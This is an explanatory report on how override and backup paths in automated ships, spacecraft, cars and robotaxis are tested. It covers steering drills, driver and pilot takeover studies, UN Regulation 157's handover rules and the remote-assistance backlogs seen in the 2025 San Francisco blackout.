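| Changed handover logic | Retest after an update | A combination of modes that nobody tried |
| Too little time on a new route | Records of real takeovers and a new timed test | Emergencies too rare to appear in the records |

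A real takeover also tests the parts it used. Braking to override the automation shows that the pedal works, but it doesn't test the off switch or the backup steering motor. Many takeovers also happen in easy conditions with every system working. To use takeovers as evidence, an operator has to record the speed, the conditions and how long each takeover took, because a simple count wouldn't show which ones were slow.

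### Steering tests at sea

Shipping has a detailed routine of checks and drills. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, covers the steering gear, the machinery that turns the rudder. The automation in these rules is conventional and either holds a heading or follows a planned track.

An older edition of the Danish Maritime Authority's rules requires the crew to test manual steering after long use of automatic steering and before entering waters that demand special caution. In heavy traffic or poor visibility, the crew must be able to take manual control immediately, and a qualified helmsman must be available "without delay".

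The crew also have to check the steering gear within 12 hours before departure. They test the main and auxiliary gear, the steering positions on the bridge, the emergency power supply and the alarms for lost power. They move the rudder through its full range, compare its actual position with the indicators, and inspect the linkage by eye. They also test communications between the bridge and the steering gear compartment.

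American rules require similar tests within 12 hours before a ship enters US waters or gets under way. *Tests before entering or getting underway*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), also requires the crew to test the batteries, run the engines ahead and astern, and run the standby generator until its temperature and pressure are steady. A shorter test would miss a generator that starts normally but overheats ten minutes later.

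A contributor to the Nautical Institute's *Check your steering gear* describes a ship whose steering failed during departure. Tugs were still attached and prevented a disaster. The contributor adds that steering gear checks need at least two people, a deck officer and an engineer.

Frequent departures make the routine harder to keep up. For ships on regular voyages of under 12 hours, with equally short stays in port, the Danish edition requires a check at least every week instead of before each departure. A ferry that makes six crossings a day could make 42 crossings between checks. Its crew use the main steering on every crossing and would soon notice if it failed, but a failure in the auxiliary gear could go unnoticed for most of the week.

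### What a drill exercises that a self-test cannot

SOLAS also requires an emergency steering drill at least once every three months. The crew must steer directly from the steering gear compartment, communicate with the bridge and, where the ship has one, use the alternative power supply. The American rule has the same three elements. A ship that does not hold regular drills may enter US waters only if its crew have held one within the previous 48 hours.

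In a typical emergency, someone on the bridge notices that the rudder no longer responds and calls for help. A crew member goes to the steering gear compartment, disconnects the bridge's control and operates the machinery from there. She usually cannot see where the ship is heading, so someone on the bridge tells her each rudder angle by telephone. She repeats the order, moves the rudder and reports its position.

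A self-test may detect a dead pump, but it cannot detect a locked compartment, a telephone that nobody can hear above the machinery, or a crew member who turns the rudder the wrong way. It also cannot measure how long the changeover takes. SOLAS requires simple instructions and a diagram on the navigation bridge and in the steering gear compartment, and a drill shows whether a tired person can follow them.

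The three-month limit between drills applies to the ship, so a crew member can join and leave without taking part in one. If drills take place every 13 weeks and an engineer joins at a random time for ten weeks, she has a 3 in 13 chance (23%) of leaving before the next drill. SOLAS separately requires officers who operate or maintain the steering gear to know how to change from one system to another. A timed drill is better evidence of that knowledge than a signed familiarisation form, although an announced drill lacks the surprise of a real failure.

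### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, and the ships must still comply with the SOLAS safety convention. IMO plans to start work in December 2026 on the framework for a trial phase. It expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

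The code is neutral about technology, so it can cover both conventional and learned navigation software. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), calls for an override that is simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. It also calls for crew and remote operators to have ample time and enough information to understand the situation. A switch may transfer control of the rudder in a second, but the operator may need several minutes to understand the traffic, so a test has to measure both times.

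A ship and its remote operations centre must never have control at the same time, and both must clearly show which one has it. The ship also needs predefined, testable fallback responses. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback should be available throughout normal operations.

Surveyors test the automated functions before they issue the first certificate. They return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and the certificate lapses if a survey is late. The code also calls for additional surveys after major changes, which can include:

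- software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability
- changes to the way the owner intends to operate the ship
- repairs after a serious failure
- changes to the list of remote centres that work with the ship

Staffing can matter even if the ship stays the same. IMO gives the example of a remote centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the owner adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval. The code also calls for crew and remote operators to train together for emergencies and system failures.

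The applicant proposes the survey and inspection requirements for its own systems. This suits a new technology, but two similar ships could have different test schedules, and an owner has a reason to propose the cheaper one.

### The Space Shuttle's unused backup

A ship's crew can practise emergency steering on an ordinary voyage, but NASA's Space Shuttle crews never engaged their backup flight computer in flight. The Shuttle's main and backup systems were both conventional automation.

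Four of the Shuttle's computers worked as a synchronised set, and engineers feared that one software error could disable all four. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, NASA therefore loaded a fifth computer with independently written backup software. IBM wrote the main software and Rockwell wrote the backup, which had to be able to continue the ascent or bring the vehicle home safely from any situation.

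The US National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) found no use of the Shuttle's backup in the flight logs up to then. After the Shuttle retired, former astronaut Mike Mullane wrote in *Amazing Stories* (2015) that no one had pressed the engage button on any of the 135 missions.

NASA kept the Space Shuttle's backup system ready by running it alongside the main system. The backup monitored everything the main system did during ascent and entry, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains. The Shuttle also carried a spare copy of the backup program in mass memory, so another computer could take over if the backup computer failed.

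Running the two systems in parallel could show that the backup had crashed or lost track of the flight. It did not test the last part of the override path, because hardware blocked the backup's commands from the flight-critical data lines until a crew member engaged the backup, according to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*. Only ground tests and simulations could show whether the button and switching hardware worked, and how the vehicle would fly under the backup's control.

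The commander and the pilot each had a button on their hand controller to engage the backup. A NASA training workbook, *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, has a section on engaging it. The *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual* explains when to take over manually and how the backup differs from the main system. The manual draws on astronauts' experience and on runs in three simulators. NASA had required from the start that the backup add little to crew training. That limit was useful because a crew would have to remember any unusual procedure from simulator sessions alone.

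According to the National Academies' 1993 review, NASA had to change the Shuttle's flight software when it altered the hardware, found errors or added functions. A change to the main program could leave the backup expecting data in an old format, so engineers would have to retest the two together even if nobody had edited the backup.

The 135 flights are evidence about the main software. By the rule of three, they suggest that crews would engage the backup on fewer than about 2.2% of similar flights. Mullane likewise credits IBM's programmers. But the backup never took control in flight, so the flight record puts no upper limit on the backup's chance of failure.

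### Cars after a software update

Car makers can send updates over the air, so a car's takeover path may change without a mechanic present. This applies to both conventional driver assistance and partly learned driving systems.

An update can affect the override even if the developers didn't intend to change it. A new map display may take processor time from the program that reads the off switch, or a new power-saving mode may put the backup computer to sleep. The manufacturer has to work out which functions share a processor, network or power supply with the updated program. Engineers can then repeat the fault-injection tests on the takeover path and compare the response times with those of the old version.

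They also need to confirm that the car runs the version they tested. For crewed spacecraft, NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* calls for change logs and checksum comparisons. A checksum is a number calculated from a program file, and it almost always changes if the file does.

Even the right version may contain an error too rare to show up in bench tests. If an update makes the override fail once in 1,000 uses, 300 trials would miss the error 74% of the time. A manufacturer can release the update to a small group of cars first, where 3,000 uses would have a 95% chance of revealing the error. This helps only if the cars report failed attempts and the manufacturer can stop the release. The first customers also bear more of the risk.

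UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to identify which approved functions a software update affects, check the update before release and track software versions. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 includes monitoring and reporting duties for fully automated vehicles, as did drafts of the global rules adopted in June 2026. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

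Incident reports are a slow way to find latent failures, which cause no incident until the main system fails too. Data on failed self-tests and slow takeovers would give regulators an earlier warning.

### A year of tests for one ship

The plan below is for a hypothetical coastal cargo ship that leaves port twice a week and has automated navigation, a small crew aboard and a remote operations centre ashore. It combines the SOLAS minimum and the voluntary code with suggested additions.

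| When | Test | Times a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 hours before departure | Full rudder movement, steering positions, alarms, emergency power and telephone | 104 | SOLAS |
| After long automated steering and before difficult waters | An officer takes manual control, steers to both sides and hands back | About 104 | SOLAS |
| Every month | An officer takes over with the navigation computer halted, while a colleague times it | 12 | Suggested |
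| Every three months | Steering from the compartment on alternative power, with the remote operators taking part | 4 | SOLAS and the code |
| Every six months | The crew cut the radio link, check that the ship enters its planned fallback state, and take over | 2 | Suggested |
| Every year | A surveyor tests the automated functions and inspects the records | 1 | The code |

Testing a standby part monthly instead of quarterly makes it about two thirds less likely, on average, to be dead. The master should hold the monthly test in open water, away from traffic, with the navigation computer ready to restart. At least one of the four compartment drills should be at night, and each watch should have a turn.

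The monthly test needs a time limit for takeover. Suppose that in the most difficult channel on the route, the crew can still turn the ship safely up to 60 seconds after a fault. Takeovers of 38, 41, 45 and 52 seconds in four successive months would all pass. But takeover has slowed by 14 seconds in three months, and the master should find out why before a test fails.

Some events call for a test before the crew rely on the automation again.

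| Event | Extra test |
|---|---|
| Update to the navigation, display or radio software | Takeover in every mode, and a survey if the update may affect compatibility, security or stability |
| Repair to the steering gear or its power supply | Full rudder movement, then steering from the compartment |
| New route or higher speed | New calculation of the time limit, then a timed takeover |
| New officer or remote operator | A supervised takeover before the first watch alone, and for ship's officers a compartment drill |
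| Second ship added to the remote centre | A drill in which both ships need help at once |
| Late or failed takeover in service | Investigation and repair, then a timed takeover before automated steering resumes in narrow waters |

The owner also has to decide how long to keep the ship's data. The code's minimum is 30 days, but a fault that begins the day after a quarterly drill may be about 90 days old when the next drill reveals it. A month of recordings would not show when the fault began or what the crew, software or weather was doing then. Keeping the data for at least a year would cover every interval in this plan.

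## Can the human take over in time and do the job?

Timing how long a ship's officer takes to take over from a halted navigation computer shows when she gained control, but not whether she understood the traffic around her or how she would have reacted outside a planned test. The person is part of the override path, and like a motor that has seized, she can be unable to do her part without anyone noticing. A pilot who has forgotten how to recognise a false speed reading flies normally until one appears. People are also harder to test than motors, because they learn from each test and behave differently when they expect one.

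### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to handle emergencies. It takes over the routine work that used to keep them skilled and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. Her examples came from conventional automation in process plants and aircraft.

An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual. If the process then swings, she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction is responsible.

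Knowledge fades as well, because people struggle to recall what they seldom use. Operators also need time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to work with.

Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve this, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

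Operators get less practice at taking over when automation is more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned through manual control, which their successors would never acquire. Her paper is a short argument with few measurements of its own, but later experiments on drivers and pilots make it possible to check parts of it.

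### How long drivers take

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

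Much of that range depends on how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took an average of 1.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond and 3.0 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with time to spare adjust their seat and check the mirrors before taking over. The 2.7-second figure is therefore neither the fastest that drivers can take over nor a safe amount of time to give them.

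Comparisons within the same experiment show more clearly what slows people down or speeds them up.

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
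| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they could wait.

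Small delays can add up. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a driver watching a mounted screen needs 2.15 seconds to take over in an urgent situation on an empty road after an audible warning. At 100 km/h, the car travels 60 metres in that time. If the driver is holding the device, has traffic around her and receives only a visual warning, the predicted time rises to about 4.0 seconds, or 112 metres.

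Crashes depend on how long the slowest drivers need to take over, which an average does not show. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow times. About 4% of them would need more than 6 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would need more than 10. The curve would not cover a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how much time is safe to allow.

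The experiments have biases in both directions. Researchers left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages look better. Most studies also tested each participant more than once, and people get faster with repetition. But only five studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator may respond more slowly because a crash can't hurt them.

### Taking the wheel without understanding the road

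Many of these experiments stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, but she can do either without knowing that there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. At a closed lane, for example, a driver who swerves after 2 seconds without looking and hits a car alongside has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror, sees the car, brakes, and steers after 4 seconds. Some experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to also publish measures of takeover quality, such as how close the car came to a collision and how sharply it accelerated sideways.

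Estimates of how much warning a driver needs are much longer than 2.7 seconds. One review concluded that a fully distracted driver cannot take over successfully with less than 7 seconds of warning. Another considered 10 seconds adequate, though it noted that the driver's state and the situation also matter.

### The handover in UN Regulation No. 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping also sets a minimum of ten seconds. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation covers what the car does, so it can apply to both conventional and partly learned driving software.

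The car has to monitor whether its driver is available. She must be in her seat with the belt fastened. The car must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not detected them, it warns her, and if she does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

At a steady 100 km/h, the handover then runs as follows:

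1. At 0 seconds, the car issues the takeover request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It switches off any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving.
2. By 4 seconds, after 111 metres, it must make the warning stronger and include one the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. At 10 seconds, after 278 metres, it may begin an automatic stop if she has not taken over (or earlier, after a severe failure).
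4. At about 17 seconds, after roughly 374 metres, it comes to rest if it brakes at 4 m/s². Its hazard lights stay on, and the driver cannot use the system again until she has restarted the engine.

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence, including during the stop. Switching off the car's screens helps if she was watching a film on one of them, but not if she is holding a phone, which delayed drivers by more than a second in the experiments.

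The regulation distinguishes an override from a deactivation. An override is a driver input that takes priority over the system while it is still active. A driver who brakes harder than the car is braking overrides its control of speed. This switches the system off if she is also holding the wheel. Otherwise, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering. Turning the wheel with enough force for long enough overrides the steering and normally switches the system off.

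During a takeover request, the driver only has to take hold of the wheel to take control, provided the car confirms that she is attentive. The car can check that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. This is a better check than hands on the wheel alone, but a driver can look straight at a motorcycle without having worked out where it is going.

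The introduction to the regulation says the driver can override the system at any time, but later clauses allow exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre. These exceptions make sense when the sensors are right, but if they detect a car that isn't there, the software may resist a driver who is steering out of danger. An engineer could test this by injecting a phantom car into the next lane and asking a driver to swerve. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. This change would not remove the conflict, because the delay applies to deactivation.

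### When there are no ten seconds

The regulation requires a car approved for 100 km/h to have sensors that can detect an obstacle at least 90 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.2 seconds at that speed. If a stationary lorry first appears at 90 metres, the driver cannot have ten seconds to take over, so the car has to brake by itself. It needs 77 metres to stop at 5 m/s², the braking rate on which the regulation bases its minimum range. A driver who took the average 2.7 seconds to touch the brake would have only 15 metres left by then.

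The ten-second handover therefore suits events that leave the automation able to drive, such as fading lane markings or the loss of one of several sensors. After a severe failure, the car may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, though it must still aim for a safe handover. The driver may not be ready either. If she falls asleep just after giving two signs of availability, up to 30 seconds can pass before the car warns her and another 15 before it must issue a takeover request. At 100 km/h, the car covers 1,250 metres in those 45 seconds.

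Cars approved under the regulation must record each takeover request and each deactivation, along with the cause. Manufacturers and regulators could use these records to find out whether real drivers respond and how long they take. The times need to be accurate only to within a second, so the records could distinguish a 3-second takeover from a 10-second one but not reliably from a 2-second one.

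### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots train far more than drivers, but they also spend most of their time supervising conventional automation. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone.

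The pilots had kept most of their handling skills. On the arrival, they were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot and 15% when flying from basic instruments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flying by hand with some automation still on could be harder than flying with none. When the pilots had to break off a landing, they missed the assigned speed in 38% of cases with the guidance display and automatic throttle, compared with 6% without them.

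They did much worse at the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height. All 16 had once learned this thoroughly, but none still practised it.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such faults. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with a lagging altimeter, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures in their airline training did no better than the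 rest.

These results support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and diagnosis more than those about physical skill. Research from 1971 found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They kept well-learned control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft's position.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This might mean that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 people cannot establish the cause. The experiment shows where the pilots were weak, but it cannot show how far they had declined because it had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots. The co-pilot also had instructions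 not to point out problems that a real colleague would have mentioned.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and within seconds one of the two co-pilots announced that he had the controls, which was a very fast takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments.

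He raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not identify the stall in time either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

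The crew had working controls and could have recovered the aircraft by lowering the nose early enough and keeping it down. But the fault that forced them to take over had also removed their speed readings and the flight computers' normal protection against stalling. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it returned when the pilot lowered the nose and the data became valid again, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning.

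The French accident bureau, BEA, found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Such a handover can succeed, since other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising height and landed safely. But the accident shows that a takeover test has to continue well after the person takes the controls, until she has identified the problem and stabilised the vehicle.

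### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a 2013 experiment in which Casner, Geven and Kent Williams examined the effect of surprise. They tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines regularly practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and at unexpected moments.

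When the emergencies came in their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Eighteen pilots are too few to show how often a surprised crew would fail in service, but because the same pilots faced both situations, a lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Routine training had taught them what to do once they knew what was happening, but had given them little practice in working that out.

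An announced drill can show that the door opens, the telephone works and the crew know the steps. Testing whether the crew can notice a problem, identify it and choose a procedure takes an unannounced drill. An operator who runs only announced drills has no direct evidence about those earlier steps.

The driving data give a rough idea of how far announced drills can mislead. Suppose a driver takes over in 2 seconds on her second attempt, when she knows that a request is coming. People save 1 second through repetition and half a second through anticipation, so her first takeover without warning would take about 3.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 42 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Adding the two effects is crude, because they may overlap.

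### Surprise without danger

There are good reasons to avoid surprise drills in service. A drill that disables the main controller also removes its protection, and a startled person may do something harmful before an instructor can intervene. The crew may also mistake a real alarm for another drill. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system. The surprise also wears off, because people who know a drill could come at any time start to watch for it, so collecting 300 first reactions requires 300 people.

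Some surprise drills are safer than others. If a car can drive and stop by itself, the manufacturer could issue an unexpected takeover request on an empty test track while the automation is fully working. The driver's response would be real, and the car would stop if she did nothing. On public roads, repeated false requests could teach drivers to ignore them. On a ship, the master could tell the officers that a drill will take place in open water at some point during the week, without giving the day or the fault. The drill would be less of a surprise, but the sea would be clear and a colleague would be ready to restart the computer.

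In a simulator, an instructor can take trainees completely by surprise at no physical risk. The faults have to vary, or people will memorise them. Some experimental evidence supports varying them, since pilots who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation afterwards. The instructor should score each stage of the response separately. In the altimeter test, all 16 pilots would have passed on noticing the fault, 11 on checking other instruments and only 4 on holding their height.

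Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Training fast, accurate control movements requires a simulator that closely matches the vehicle, but Casner and colleagues suggest that simple computer-based simulators may be enough for navigation and fault diagnosis. An airline could therefore give pilots short diagnostic exercises far more often than it can book them a full flight simulator. Mir's commander went four months without either kind of practice.

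Ordinary work can provide practice too. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and many airlines let pilots switch off some of the automation when conditions are good. Following the guidance display by hand is probably not enough practice for pilots, according to Casner and colleagues, because the display still interprets the instruments for them. Manual flying keeps skills in use, but pilots choose when to start it, so an airline still needs unexpected simulator events to test how they respond when they have to take over without warning.

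## What backs up a driverless car with nobody at the wheel?

A robotaxi has no driver to take over. If its software cannot continue, the car has to stop by itself, and any further help comes from people elsewhere. This can work well for one car but badly for a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions, partly because remote staff could not respond to their requests for help fast enough. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some in fast traffic. Both fleets use partly learned driving software, but the problem in San Francisco was a shortage of staff to handle requests, and the main suspected cause in Wuhan is a lost data link.

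### From the car's own stop to the door handle

A driverless car has to be able to stop itself without a radio link, because losing the link may be the reason for stopping. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a call for help from one of Aurora's driverless lorries, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

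If the car's software only needs help deciding what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistant. At Waymo, the question goes to a pool of assistants, and whoever answers it may get their next question from a different car. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others request a path around an obstacle. The software can reject any answer.

Few companies allow remote driving. Tesla's staff may drive a stopped car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) after everything else has failed, rather than wait for somebody to come and move it. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a short delay in the camera picture still leaves some margin. Waymo has a tool that can edge a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training, so, like the Space Shuttle's backup computer, it had no record in service.

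When remote help fails, the company can send roadside staff, who have to get through any traffic jam the car has caused. Police officers and firefighters may arrive first. The passenger may have an emergency button and can usually open the door. But a button that calls the company depends on the same network, and perhaps the same staff, as remote help does.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked companies about their remote staff. The seven replies he received, including Aurora's, describe the following arrangements.

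| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | What the car does if it loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | One centre in Michigan | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | One centre in Las Vegas | Moves to a safe position or stops |
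| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US centres | Comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort | Texas and California | Not stated |
| Waymo | Give advice; 2 mph tool for rare cases | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Several US centres | Can pull over by itself |

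A company with only one centre could lose all its remote help at once through a common-cause failure, such as a fire alarm there. Waymo and Zoox say they can transfer work between centres.

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report finds that a message typically takes about 100 to 300 milliseconds to travel one way between car and assistant. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

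Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. These delays exclude the time an assistant needs to receive the question, look at the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The same car would travel 139 metres in ten seconds, so the assistant's response time matters far more than the distance to the Philippines.

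Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office cites this case against the companies' argument that slow or mistaken advice is harmless because the car checks it before acting. The case shows that the check can fail, though not how often. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, therefore argues that regulators should judge the car and its assistants as one system. They should also be tested together, because the car's software and the assistant could each pass alone and still make a bad decision jointly.

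### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The blackout began with a substation fire and cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police directed traffic by hand. The city's emergency department advised people to stay home.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion.

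Videos showed some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others had stopped in the middle, and drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

Waymo did not say how many crossings its cars attempted, so the 7,000 completed crossings don't show how often the cars failed. The failure rate would be about 1.4% if they attempted 7,100 crossings and 12.5% if they attempted 8,000. Waymo also did not say how many requests or stalled cars there were, or how long the longest wait was.

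According to Waymo, the confirmation step was a precaution from its early deployment that had worked during smaller outages. By December 2025, Waymo still used the same step but had more than 2,500 cars in several cities, so many more cars could request confirmation at the same time.

Two academic critics, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, saw the blackout as a warning about larger disasters. In a news report carried by Cyprus Mail, Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Both favoured extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

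Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noticed a different problem in the pictures. Some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers the car at the back of such a jam cannot get it moving until a colleague has released the car in front. Somebody has to see the whole jam and decide the order in which to release the cars, but a pool of assistants who are handed questions one car at a time may have nobody in that role.

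Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters. The update should mean fewer questions to assistants, but Waymo introduced those questions as a safety check. The company has not published how often an assistant's answer had stopped a car from making a bad crossing, so outsiders cannot judge the tradeoff.

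### How a backlog forms

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, together they could answer 140 a minute, enough to handle one request from every car about every 21 minutes.

Suppose a blackout hits 1,000 of those cars, about as many as Waymo has in San Francisco, and each sends a help request every five minutes. That makes 200 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by 60 a minute, even if the other 2,000 cars send none.

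The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it asks again, the numbers settle at 700 cars driving, 70 being helped and 230 waiting. The 700 moving cars send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. Each car waits about 1.6 minutes. The same reasoning gives the other rows below.

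| Driving time between requests | Time per answer | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 230 | 1.6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 650 | 4.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 580 | 8.3 minutes |

Waits grow sharply when each answer takes longer, and an unusual situation may well take longer to assess. The table also shows how suddenly queues form. An operator whose cars ask for help every ten minutes sees no queue and might assume it has plenty of room to grow.

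Apart from the staffing and fleet sizes, these figures are assumptions. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an assistant replies, which would shorten the queue. But assistants may answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 may be available for a given question. The example also leaves out cars stuck behind other stalled cars.

A yearly average would hide the problem. If 999 requests in 1,000 receive an answer in 10 seconds and the other waits 8 minutes, the average is only about 10.5 seconds. A regulator should ask for the longest waits in the busiest hour.

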